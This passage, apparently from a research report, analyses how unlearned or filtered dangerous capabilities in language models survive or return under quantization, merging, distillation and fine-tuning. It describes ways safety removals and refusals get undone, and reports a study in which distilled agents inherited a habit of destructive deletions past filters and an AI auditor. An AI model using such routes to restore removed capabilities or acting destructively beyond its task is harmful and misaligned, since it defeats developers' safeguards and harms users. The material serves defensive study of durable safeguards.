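| 8 bits | 256 | 0.000625 | 0.03125 | 0.02875 |

At 4 bits the old and new values become identical, so the unlearning no longer has any effect on this weight. At 8 bits they remain different. If most weights behave like this one, the 4-bit version of the cleaned model B′ is almost the same as the 4-bit version of the original model B.

Some small changes survive rounding because the weight was already near the border between two levels. At 4 bits, where the levels are 0.01 apart, a change of 0.002 moves about a fifth of the weights to the next level if they are spread evenly between the borders. After rounding, those weights have changed by the full 0.01 and the rest haven't changed at all, which may be why the removed knowledge often comes back only in part.

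### The first experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested this on two models with 7 billion weights, one trained on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels. They tried to remove some of the articles from the first model and the novels from the second, using either gradient ascent or a gentler variant, NPO. They ran each method alone, with extra training on the retain set, and with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on that set. Both additions were meant to protect the model's other abilities.

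When the removal method included a constraint, the models kept an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits. At 8 bits, the results were close to those at full precision. The table gives the results for the novels. The recitation score measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the book, and the last column gives the full-precision score on questions about related material that the model should have kept. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

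| Model | Recitation, full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Retained material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 |
| Gradient ascent, output penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
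| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
| NPO, output penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 |

Quantizing the model trained without the novels didn't help it recite them, so the cleaned models must have kept the text in their weights. Gradient ascent used by itself damaged the model so badly that it also scored zero on the material it should have kept, which is the only reason the removal appears to survive quantization perfectly.

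Rounding to 4 bits normally makes a model slightly worse, but it made some of the cleaned models better. For the model cleaned with gradient ascent and the output penalty, the score on retained material rose from 33.7 to 51.3, about the same as the original model's score at 4 bits. This is the expected result if rounding had nearly turned the cleaned model back into the original.

Zhang and colleagues also tried GPTQ and AWQ, two more careful methods that use sample texts to reduce the errors quantizing introduces. On the news articles, the removed knowledge came back to about the same extent.

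Small training steps can't be the whole explanation, though. The model learned the novels at the same learning rate the researchers later used to unlearn them, and most of what it learned survived rounding to 4 bits. Perhaps suppressing a text requires less total change to the weights than memorising it. That would fit the evidence from relearning that these methods hide knowledge but leave most of it in place.

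Knowledge of weapons would usually come from pretraining, not from a late round of fine-tuning on a few books. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer to that case, since it targeted what a model knew about 200 famous people. Gradient ascent lowered the score on questions about them from 76.4 to 27.6, and rounding to 4 bits raised it back to 49.3. NPO held up better, with rounding raising the score from 36.1 to 42.7. The researchers also trained the model to say that it didn't know the answers, a form of refusal training. Rounding raised that model's score from 25.7 to 47.3, so it can weaken refusals too, at least on harmless questions.

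### Larger changes in fewer places

If rounding cancels small changes, a developer could make larger ones. Zhang and colleagues tried learning rates about ten times as high, but changed only the parts of the network that mattered most for the forget set. With NPO and retain training, this cut the 4-bit model's score for reciting the novels from 66.0 to 0.0. With gradient ascent, it also stopped the recovery, but the model's score on a test of general facts fell to zero. They call the method very sensitive to its settings.

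Several later methods also confine the changes to a small part of the model or to an adapter. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) train an adapter to do the unlearning at a high learning rate, then merge it into the weights before rounding. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) introduce MASC, which also trains an adapter. It lowers the probability of each word in the forgotten text only until a few likely alternatives can compete with it. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change part of four neighbouring layers to push the activations for unwanted text away from their original direction.

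All three groups tested their methods on the Harry Potter novels, so it is possible to compare them with the earlier results:

| Experiment | Method | Recitation, full precision | Recitation, 4 bits | Retained material, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | NPO, output penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 |
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | NPO, output penalty | 0.0 | 49.2 | 67.7 |
| Abitante and colleagues | NPO, output penalty | 51.4 | 38.7 | 60.3 |
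| Abitante and colleagues | The same, with an adapter | 16.8 | 17.0 | 41.8 |
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | SimNPO, a simpler NPO | 0.0 | 71.3 | 47.8 |
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | RMU | 11.1 | 8.4 | 60.8 |
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | MASC | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65.3 |
| Fang and colleagues | KUDA | 0.1 | 1.6 | 62.0 |

Recovery through rounding is therefore still a problem for some methods in 2026, but not all. MASC and KUDA did best on this test. Both stopped the recitation without ruining the model, and the recitation hardly returned when the model was rounded to 4 bits.

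Abitante and colleagues present adapters as a way to prevent recovery, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Ordinary unlearning, without adapters, showed almost no recovery either, with no memorisation score rising by more than 1.4 points at 4 bits. Ordinary NPO had removed only about half of the recitation, so there was less for rounding to restore. On the news articles, one of the adapter methods lowered recitation only from 56.9 to 52.3, so little could return. Adapters did often reduce the harm that rounding did to the model's other abilities. With NPO and retain training, the 4-bit model scored 58.1 on retained material with the adapter and 50.2 without it.

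MASC did less well on the news articles. Recitation rose from 1.1 to 5.8 at 4 bits, and the score on questions about the forgotten articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of a 4-bit model that never trained on them. But the MASC model had already lost more than half of its score on retained articles before rounding, so some of its apparent forgetting may be general damage to the model. Di Gennaro and colleagues don't report how well any of the models kept their other abilities after rounding.

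The results for RMU conflict. Di Gennaro and colleagues found no recovery, while Zhang and colleagues found that recitation of the novels after RMU rose from 14.2 to 50.5 when they quantized the model to 4 bits. However, their RMU model's score on retained material also rose, from zero to 41.8, so quantization reversed general damage to the model and restored the novels along with everything else. The two groups evidently applied RMU with different strength. A developer can't assume that a method's published result will hold for its own model and settings.

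How well a removal survives rounding also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran NPO on the same news articles and novels with four optimizers. Before rounding, the models performed about equally well. After 4-bit rounding with GPTQ, much more knowledge returned in models trained with Adam, the usual choice, or the more sophisticated Sophia than in those trained with a crude version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each change. Lang and colleagues argue that cruder, noisier updates make a model's forgetting harder to disturb. If so, a developer could make a removal more durable by changing the optimizer, without a new unlearning method.

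### A test on dangerous knowledge

Fang and colleagues also tested KUDA on WMDP, the benchmark of dangerous knowledge, where random guessing gets about 25 percent of the answers right. The table shows the biology scores, with MMLU scores as a check on other abilities.

| Model | Version | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 63.8% | 58.1% |
| | Cleaned, full precision | 29.9% | 57.1% |
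| | Cleaned, 8 bits | 29.9% | 57.1% |
| | Cleaned, 4 bits | 29.3% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.6% | 63.3% |
| | Cleaned, full precision | 29.2% | 60.6% |
| | Cleaned, 8 bits | 29.4% | 59.6% |
| | Cleaned, 4 bits | 25.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 74.2% | 73.0% |
| | Cleaned, full precision | 28.4% | 68.9% |
| | Cleaned, 8 bits | 27.6% | 69.1% |
| | Cleaned, 4 bits | 26.7% | 65.1% |

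Neither the biology knowledge nor the cybersecurity knowledge returned in any of the three models. The models also still worked, although Llama lost almost 8 points on MMLU when quantized to 4 bits. Fang and colleagues didn't quantize the original models or models cleaned with other methods, so the experiment can't show whether KUDA is the reason the knowledge didn't return. WMDP knowledge might be harder to restore by quantization, whichever method removed it.

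Surviving quantization also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In one lab's test, RMU's removal held after 4-bit quantization, yet a little fine-tuning restores most of what RMU removes. Quantization rounds the model's weights, which disturbs the model less than training aimed at the missing knowledge.

### Pruning works differently

These quantization results don't automatically apply to pruning, because rounding shifts nearly every weight, while pruning sets some weights to zero and, in its simplest form, leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose pruning removes every weight smaller than 0.01 in absolute value. The weight that unlearning lowered from 0.031 to 0.029 keeps its new value, so this part of the removal remains. If the threshold were 0.030, pruning would remove the weight from B′ but not from B, and the difference between the two models at that weight would grow from 0.002 to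 0.031. Pruning can therefore strengthen a removal as well as weaken it.

Deleting whole layers is probably the greater danger. Some methods, including KUDA, concentrate the removal in a few neighbouring layers. If those layers block the use of knowledge that the model also stores elsewhere, deleting them might let the model use it again. But the deletion would also remove whatever else those layers contributed, so the model might be too damaged to use the knowledge. People often fine-tune a pruned model to repair it, which could also bring the knowledge back. An experiment would have to test the model both after the pruning and after the repair.

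### What a developer can test before release

A developer can make and test compressed versions of a cleaned model before releasing it. Quantizing requires little computing power and no access to the forget set, so there is no good reason to skip it. The tests should cover 8-bit and 4-bit versions, made with both simple rounding and the popular calibrated methods, and any pruned versions that users are likely to make. It would also make sense to fine-tune the cleaned model on harmless data and then quantize it, because many derivatives go through both steps.

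The developer should compare each compressed version of the cleaned model, B′, with the original, B, compressed in the same way, to separate the effect of the removal from the damage done by compression. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one cleaned model scored 75.6 on recitation at 4 bits, which was 76 percent of the original's score at full precision but 89 percent of the original's score at 4 bits. The developer should also test general abilities at every precision, both to catch a ruined model and because a sudden improvement after quantization is a warning that quantization may have reversed the removal.

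The developer can also check the removal without asking the models any questions, by rounding the weights of B and B′ and counting how many still differ. If almost none do, the two quantized models will behave alike, and the removal has failed at that precision. A large difference is less informative, since the weights that differ may not be the ones that affect the capability.

These tests cover only copies made from B′. Existing quantized copies of B never contained the removal, and a weight patch may not help them. In the example, the 4-bit copy of B stores the weight as 0.030. Adding the developer's change of −0.002 gives 0.028, which rounds back to 0.030. Every weight in such a copy is already exactly on a level, so rounding erases any change smaller than half a step. The holder could store the patched weights at higher precision, but the file would then lose the small size that was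 the reason for quantizing. It is simpler to discard the old copy and make a new one from B′.

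## What do merging and distillation pass on?

Fine-tuned, quantized and pruned models usually start from a single parent, which either had the capability removed or didn't. A merge can combine parents of both kinds, and a distilled model may have none of its teacher's weights.

### Half the change, but not half the effect

In the family of five models, M is the average of D1, which descends from the original model B, and D2, which descends from the cleaned model B′. Suppose the removal lowered one weight from 0.50 to 0.30 and neither fine-tuner changed it. The weight is then 0.40 in M, so M has half of the removal's change. In an equal merge of more models, the share of the change that remains equals the share of parents that have it, so a merge of ten models, nine of them cleaned, has nine tenths of the change.

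The effect on behaviour can be larger or smaller than that share. Suppose a dangerous answer takes two steps inside the network, with strengths x and y, and the model's dangerous ability is their product, xy. A removal that erases both steps lowers x and y from 1 to 0. Half of this change lowers each strength to 0.5 and the ability to 0.25, which removes three quarters of the ability.

Now suppose the removal leaves the knowledge intact and adds a block with two parts, one that detects the question and one that stops the answer. If x and y are the strengths of the two parts, the ability is 1 − xy, and the removal raises both x and y from 0 to 1. Halfway between the original model and the edited one, x and y are both 0.5 and the ability is 0.75, so half the change removes only a quarter of the ability. Real networks are far more complicated, but this is one reason to think erasure might survive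 a merge better than suppression.

In image generators, a small change in the merging proportions can make a concept disappear. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed artistic styles and objects from a version of Stable Diffusion, then mixed the original and cleaned weights in different proportions. For many of these concepts, the pictures looked unchanged over a wide range of mixtures, and a classifier still recognised the concept nearly 100 percent of the time until, at some proportion, its accuracy collapsed to zero. That threshold differed between concepts, so an equal merge would keep some intact and lose others completely, and nobody could predict which from the proportions alone.

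### Mixing language models with their originals

It is hard to find tests of merges exactly like M, where an unlearned language model is averaged with an ordinary fine-tune of the original. The closest evidence comes from mixing a model with an earlier version of itself.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their versions from before chat training, in proportions from 10 to 90 percent. As the share of the earlier version grew, scores for avoiding toxic language fell to about that version's level, between 43 and 60 percent. Scores on WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60 and 62 percent. This would be expected if both versions had the knowledge but only the chat version had learned to avoid toxic language.

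The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, because the earlier version is already public and any mixture is at least as safe. The point about public availability is reasonable for deliberate misuse. But a mixture could be less safe, since it might keep the chat model's skill at following instructions and lose its refusals, which would make it more useful to an attacker than either parent. The argument also doesn't address the risk to someone who downloads M believing that it is clean because one of its parents was.

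An experiment with unlearned models gave a more encouraging result. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid the repeated trial runs that unlearning usually needs. The method starts with the original model and two unlearned versions of it that differ only in their random training seed. It mixes the original with the better unlearned version in several proportions, keeps the best mix, and then mixes that with the other unlearned version in the same way.

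They tried this on Zephyr-7B, which scored 52.8 percent on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and 58.5 percent on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The table compares the mixtures with the best single model from several tuning runs. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent.

| Unlearning method | WMDP, best single model | WMDP, mixture | MMLU, best single model | MMLU, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
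| Gradient difference | 27.0% | 26.0% | 44.4% | 49.3% |
| NPO | 28.6% | 27.4% | 50.1% | 51.2% |
| SimNPO | 29.0% | 28.2% | 50.5% | 51.8% |
| WGA | 27.7% | 26.4% | 51.0% | 53.7% |

Mixing in some of the original model can therefore repair part of the damage that unlearning did to other abilities without bringing back the dangerous knowledge. But Yang and colleagues chose the proportions by measuring the results, and hobbyists who average two models usually don't test the result for virology knowledge.

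The proportions made a large difference in their other experiments, which used facts about invented authors. They scored each mixture by

deviation = 100 × √(forget² + (1 − retain)²)

where "forget" and "retain" measure how much the model still reproduces of each set, so that 0 is perfect. With a coarse search over proportions, a Llama model scored 46.3, and with a finer search it scored 25.2. In a separate test on a Qwen model, a plain equal average of all the unlearned candidates scored 80.1, against 42.6 for a weighted selection of them. An equal merge can evidently turn out badly even when every parent has had the removal.

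Yang and colleagues attribute their success to the unlearned models lying in the same region of good performance, so that points between them also work. This may make the removal less durable, because Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers suggest that a removal may be easy to undo if the unlearned model mixes smoothly with the original. When Yang and colleagues tried to restore the forgotten facts by fine-tuning, the mixtures were about as resistant as the single models, some slightly more and some slightly less.

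### Merging several removals into one model

A developer may want to remove biology knowledge this year and hacking skills the next. Lee, Mai and colleagues found that an image generator no longer produced meaningful pictures after they had removed twelve concepts one at a time. Removing all the concepts together did less harm, but each new request meant starting again from the original model.

Merging offers a way around this. Lee, Mai and colleagues removed each concept separately from the original model, kept only the largest weight changes in each cleaned model, and averaged the results. Of the three simple remedies they compared, this one best preserved the model's other abilities, and in a test on celebrities' faces it did so without weakening the removals. But a plain average of twelve models would keep only a twelfth of each removal's change unless the other removals changed the same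 weights in the same way, so keeping every concept removed requires a stronger combination. The researchers leave to future work whether an attacker could recover the concepts.

Merging can also repair a derivative. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes SafeMERGE, a method that merges only selected layers of a fine-tuned model to preserve its safety training. The survey also warns that the same arithmetic can remove safety training, and that merging cautiously enough to preserve a model's other skills may not fix the safety problem.

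### What a student copies from its teacher

In the usual form of distillation, the teacher and the student read the same text, and at each position both assign a probability to every possible next word. Training reduces

error = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

where the sum runs over all the words in the vocabulary. The error is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Some developers use a cheaper form, in which the teacher writes text and the student trains on it as it would on any other text.

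Either way, the student learns from what the teacher does on the chosen texts, so it should not pick up knowledge that never affects the teacher's predictions on them. This favours unlearning over refusal training. A model that has only learned to refuse will turn down a dangerous question in a chat, but it may still predict the next word of a virology textbook very well, and a student that copies those predictions learns virology. Unlearning is meant to make these predictions worse, which leaves the student less to copy.

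Lee and colleagues tested this idea by training a second student to copy the English-only model, this time starting from random weights instead of the bilingual model's. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, whereas the first student had relearned it quickly. The two students behaved almost identically before the relearning, so the difference must have come from their starting weights.

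A developer who wants to remove a capability from a model doesn't normally have a version that never learned it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the English-only teacher with a model that had learned English and Korean and then unlearned Korean. The models were small, with 100 million weights, and had trained on a billion tokens of each language. In a second experiment, the researchers removed multiplication and division from a model but kept addition and subtraction.

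Researchers tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and MaxEnt, which makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible on the forget set (the data to be unlearned). They then distilled each unlearned model into a student of the same design with random starting weights. To see how easily the capability returned, they fine-tuned every model on the forget set for 500 steps at several learning rates and counted the most successful attempt. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

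How well the student resisted relearning depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, the MaxEnt teacher had 80 percent accuracy on the skills it should have kept and 1.3 percent on those it should have lost. The RMU teacher scored 62 and 6.8 percent, and its student resisted relearning less well. Distillation can make a good removal last, but the student also copies any of the unwanted capability that still shows in the teacher's outputs.

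### What it costs

Training a student from random weights takes a great deal of computing. Compared with retraining on filtered data, it mainly reduces the amount of labelling needed. Lee and colleagues needed labels for less than 0.01 percent of the training text, while perfect filtering would require checking all of it.

To save computing as well, they developed a method called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

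student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

The student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model when α is 0, and from scratch when α and β are both 1. The researchers then distilled the unlearned model into the damaged student until the student recovered at least 95 percent of its teacher's performance on what it should keep, or had been through the training data once. More damage made the removal harder to reverse, but the repair took more computing. At the strongest setting, UNDO's removal was as hard to reverse as that from retraining on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80 percent of the computing.

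That is still most of the cost of a new model, and few developers would pay it to fix a model they have already released. Unlearning before distilling makes more sense for a developer who already planned to distil a large model into a smaller one, because the unlearning step adds little to the cost.

The evidence on dangerous knowledge is thinner. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with α at 0.25 and no random noise, which meant shrinking every weight by a quarter. They distilled on text amounting to 0.015 percent of the model's original training data. Across seven kinds of relearning attack, WMDP scores recovered more slowly than after unlearning alone. However, the model's MMLU score was 4.88 percent lower on average, and some other methods struck a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Because the student started from a shrunken copy of the teacher's weights,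 the experiment doesn't show how well a removal of weapons knowledge lasts in a student trained from scratch.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a post by one of the researchers, is more pessimistic. It argues that networks don't store capabilities separately, so removing one for good means rebuilding structure that many other skills share. On this view, a lasting removal requires enough damage to the weights, but that damage doesn't guarantee it, and the search for a lasting method that needs little compute may be misguided. The post is a personal account based largely on small models, but it is consistent with how easily fine-tuning undoes most removals.

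### Students that start from an existing model

Some methods called distillation start from the original model's weights instead of fresh ones. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets an instruction before each question, for example that it has unlearned the Harry Potter books and should answer as if it never knew them. The student gets only the question and learns to give the same answers. Training compares the teacher's and student's raw scores, from which the model computes its probabilities, only for the words the teacher rates most likely.

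This needs very little data. Zhong and colleagues used 100 questions for Harry Potter and 200 each for WMDP's biology and cybersecurity subjects, with no dangerous answers. They report better forgetting than earlier methods and less damage to other abilities. The change persists after the instruction is removed because training has built it into the weights.

But those weights are the original model's. The DUET student is in the same position as the bilingual model in the Korean experiment, so the removal may not last if somebody fine-tunes it. Zhong and colleagues emphasise robustness to reworded prompts, which is an easier test.

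The student's starting weights therefore matter as much as the choice of teacher:

| Student starts from | Taught by the original, B | Taught by the cleaned model, B′ |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Learns whatever B shows on the training texts | Learns only what B′ still shows |
| The weights of B | Already has the capability | Probably hides the capability, and could relearn it quickly |
| Another developer's model | Has that model's knowledge and may add B's | Still has that model's knowledge |

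The last row covers training another company's open model on answers written by B′. The resulting model may be named after the cleaned teacher but still retain all the knowledge in that open model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can learn things that aren't visible in its training data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a second copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

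A simplified calculation suggests why this happens when the two start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount, δ. Let J be a table of how much each output on the training text responds to each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jδ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, and the overlap between this step and δ is

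δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about, and usually moves it closer. If the models started from unrelated weights, δ isn't small and the calculation doesn't apply.

By the same reasoning, fine-tuning the cleaned model B′ on harmless text generated by the original B would pull B′ back towards B, because the teacher differs from the student by −r, the reverse of the removal. This would happen even if none of the text concerned biology. These experiments did not test that prediction. People often train models on text from other models, so it is worth measuring how much of a removal such training undoes.

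Subliminal learning may be too weak to matter in practice. In the Qwen and Gemma models that Nief and colleagues studied, it depended on the prompt and the size of the adapter, and it vanished with full fine-tuning. One Qwen student, trained with its usual opening instruction, mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers about animals, up from 8.9 percent before training. When the test omitted that instruction, the figure was 12.9 percent. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of adapters.

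Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) partly disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, and also found it between models with different starting weights, which earlier work had suggested was impossible. The effect was far less reliable between such models, as their results for students trained on number lists show. The middle column is the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and the last is the typical rise among those students.

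| Teacher and student | Students above all comparisons | Median rise in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Fresh weights therefore give a student strong but incomplete protection against inheriting hidden traits. *Bitter Lessons* relies on the older and, it now seems, too optimistic view that these traits don't pass between models with different starting weights.

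Tang and colleagues also studied students that copy the teacher's probabilities, as in Lee and colleagues' method. Even on text without animals, a teacher with a favourite animal put related words among its ten most likely next words more than a hundred times as often as an unbiased model did. A student can learn from these probabilities even if the words never appear in the text. When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison, most of the effect disappeared. A teacher whose dangerous knowledge was not fully removed might pass it on in the same way, through words it rates as likely but never writes. Copying the probabilities of only the teacher's few most likely words would not reliably prevent this, since doing so sometimes made the transfer stronger.

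These experiments all concern preferences, and both models already knew what a cat or a wolf was. Passing on a detailed laboratory protocol through number lists would require far more information, and none of the experiments tested anything like it.

### Unsafe habits survive filtering

Preferences can be dangerous too. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something, then had it work through 400 safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. They discarded every record of the safe tasks that contained one of 25 deletion-related word patterns or named a destructive tool, and trained a student on the rest.

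The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file that it could delete, archive or flag. With Llama-3.1-8B as both teacher and student, the student's first choice was destructive 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the untrained model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent across training runs. When the models had working tools and could investigate first, 33.9 percent of the student's attempts permanently destroyed something, compared with 6.4 percent of the untrained model's.

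The effect was smaller between Llama models of different sizes, at 13 to 15 points above the untrained student. It also appeared, on average, when a Llama model taught a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that hidden preferences also passed between models that process images, and that the effect was stronger with more training data.

The filter may have helped pass on the habit. It kept only 64, 127 and 245 of the 400 records in three runs, but nearly all of the records from comparison teachers, so the teacher had been bringing up deletion even in tasks that didn't call for it. Removing so many records can skew the remaining set without making any single record look suspicious. Dang, Xie and Younis found that an AI auditor checking records one at a time didn't prevent the transfer either.

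These students already knew how to delete a file and acquired only a readiness to do it. In capability removal, the closest parallel is the loss of refusals. If an uncensored derivative writes the training data for a new model, the new model might still become more willing to answer dangerous questions even when those questions are filtered out of the data. A student that lacks the underlying knowledge would have little to reveal, which is another reason to use unlearning before distillation rather than rely on refusal training alone.

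### A new line without the old weights

Distillation can also pass a capability to models the developer doesn't control. Suppose someone used B as a teacher before the developer removed anything, and the training texts included advanced biology. The student, S, can learn that biology from B's answers or predictions without copying any of B's weights. Fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies of S then form a new family of models that B's developer has no part in.

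Cleaning B has no effect on this family, and a weight patch made for B won't work on S. S's page may not mention B either, so a warning passed from parent model to child model could reach B's own descendants but never reach S. Finding such students requires comparing how models behave.

How much S learns from B depends on which of B's outputs it was trained on. A student trained only on B's solutions to school maths problems would pick up little virology, while one trained on B's predictions across a large part of the web could pick up a good deal. A developer who learns that S exists therefore has to test it directly. If S has the capability, its maker can run an unlearning method on it, though the removal may not last, or repeat the distillation from random weights with B′ as the teacher, which requires the original texts and about as much computing as the first time.

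## Can a capability be removed deeply enough that descendants lack it?

The surest way to keep a capability out of a model's descendants is probably never to teach it to the model. Fine-tuning, merging or rounding the weights can uncover knowledge that is still in them, but can't uncover virology that the model never learned.

### Filtering the training data

The main test of this idea on language models is *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered training documents using terms typical of dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B list these terms from 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had collected on the subject. In the last stage of training, which used more specialised text, the strong filter removed 9.36 percent of the documents.

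Many documents that contain these terms are harmless, so in the last stage the weak filter sent the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as safe. This reduced the share of documents removed to 4.96 percent. Even the most thorough use of the classifier, on documents from both stages, increased the computation used in training by only 0.83 percent.

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Ordinary WMDP scores would have been misleading, because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, so they used two harder versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, each option is scored without showing the model the rest, and the one to which it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer.

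| Training data | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

The strongly filtered model does no better than guessing when it rates each answer separately. It still scores above the 25 percent expected from guessing on multiple choice, perhaps because general knowledge of biology is enough to rule out some options.

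To test whether this ignorance would last, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 papers twice over, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training better than unfiltered models protected with Circuit Breakers, and they estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards added after training.

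Harmless fine-tuning matters more for ordinary derivatives. After a similar amount of training on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' biology scores hadn't changed, but the protection from Circuit Breakers quickly failed. The maker of D2 is therefore unlikely to restore a filtered capability by accident while working on an unrelated subject. Rounding shouldn't restore it either, judging by Zhang and colleagues' model, which was trained without the Harry Potter novels.

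### How much protection does filtering give?

The attack on the filtered models took 17 hours on two GPUs and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and point out that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum covered the questions as well as the documents, which are published papers, so a similar collection of documents might cost much less. Detailed instructions for making a weapon would be harder to find.

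A filtered model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. The researchers had an AI model write 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences did when the researchers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model on the subject. A derivative with a search tool may therefore answer questions that it could not answer from its weights alone. O'Brien and colleagues think this gives an attacker limited help, because someone who can search for the right paper can also read it. It may give more help to an attacker who needs the model to explain the paper.

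Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, which were trained on data that excluded toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a willingness to comply with harmful requests requires no special knowledge. A developer who filters out virology would still need refusal training for other dangers, and derivatives could lose that training.

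### Larger models and imperfect filters

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are small by current standards and had no chat training. Large developers filter their data too, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless page can stay in the training data while the model learns nothing from its dangerous passages. They tested models of up to 1.8 billion weights. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject more in larger models. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge during pretraining, adds that token-level filtering tolerates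 labelling mistakes if pretraining uses enough computing, and works less well if it starts late.

This trend would be encouraging if it continued, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is over 1,500 times as large as the biggest of these models. A larger model might also be better at inferring missing facts from its other knowledge, or at learning them from a few documents.

Developers of biological models, which are trained on genetic or protein sequences, also rely on filtering. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites work in which fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much protection the filter gave.

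Some dangerous text will get past any filter, so another approach is to label as much dangerous text as possible, confine what the model learns from it to a chosen set of weights, and then delete those weights. *DETER* reports that one such method, SGTM, withstands adversarial fine-tuning and can do better than filtering when the labels are imperfect. The developer has to delete the weights before releasing the model, because anyone with the complete file would have the capability too.

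### Rehearsing the attack

A developer who can't afford to retrain a model can try to make unlearning harder to reverse. One way is to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during the unlearning and adjust the weights until the attack makes little progress. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced one such method, TAR, in 2024. The risk is that the model resists the attack only because it has become bad at learning anything.

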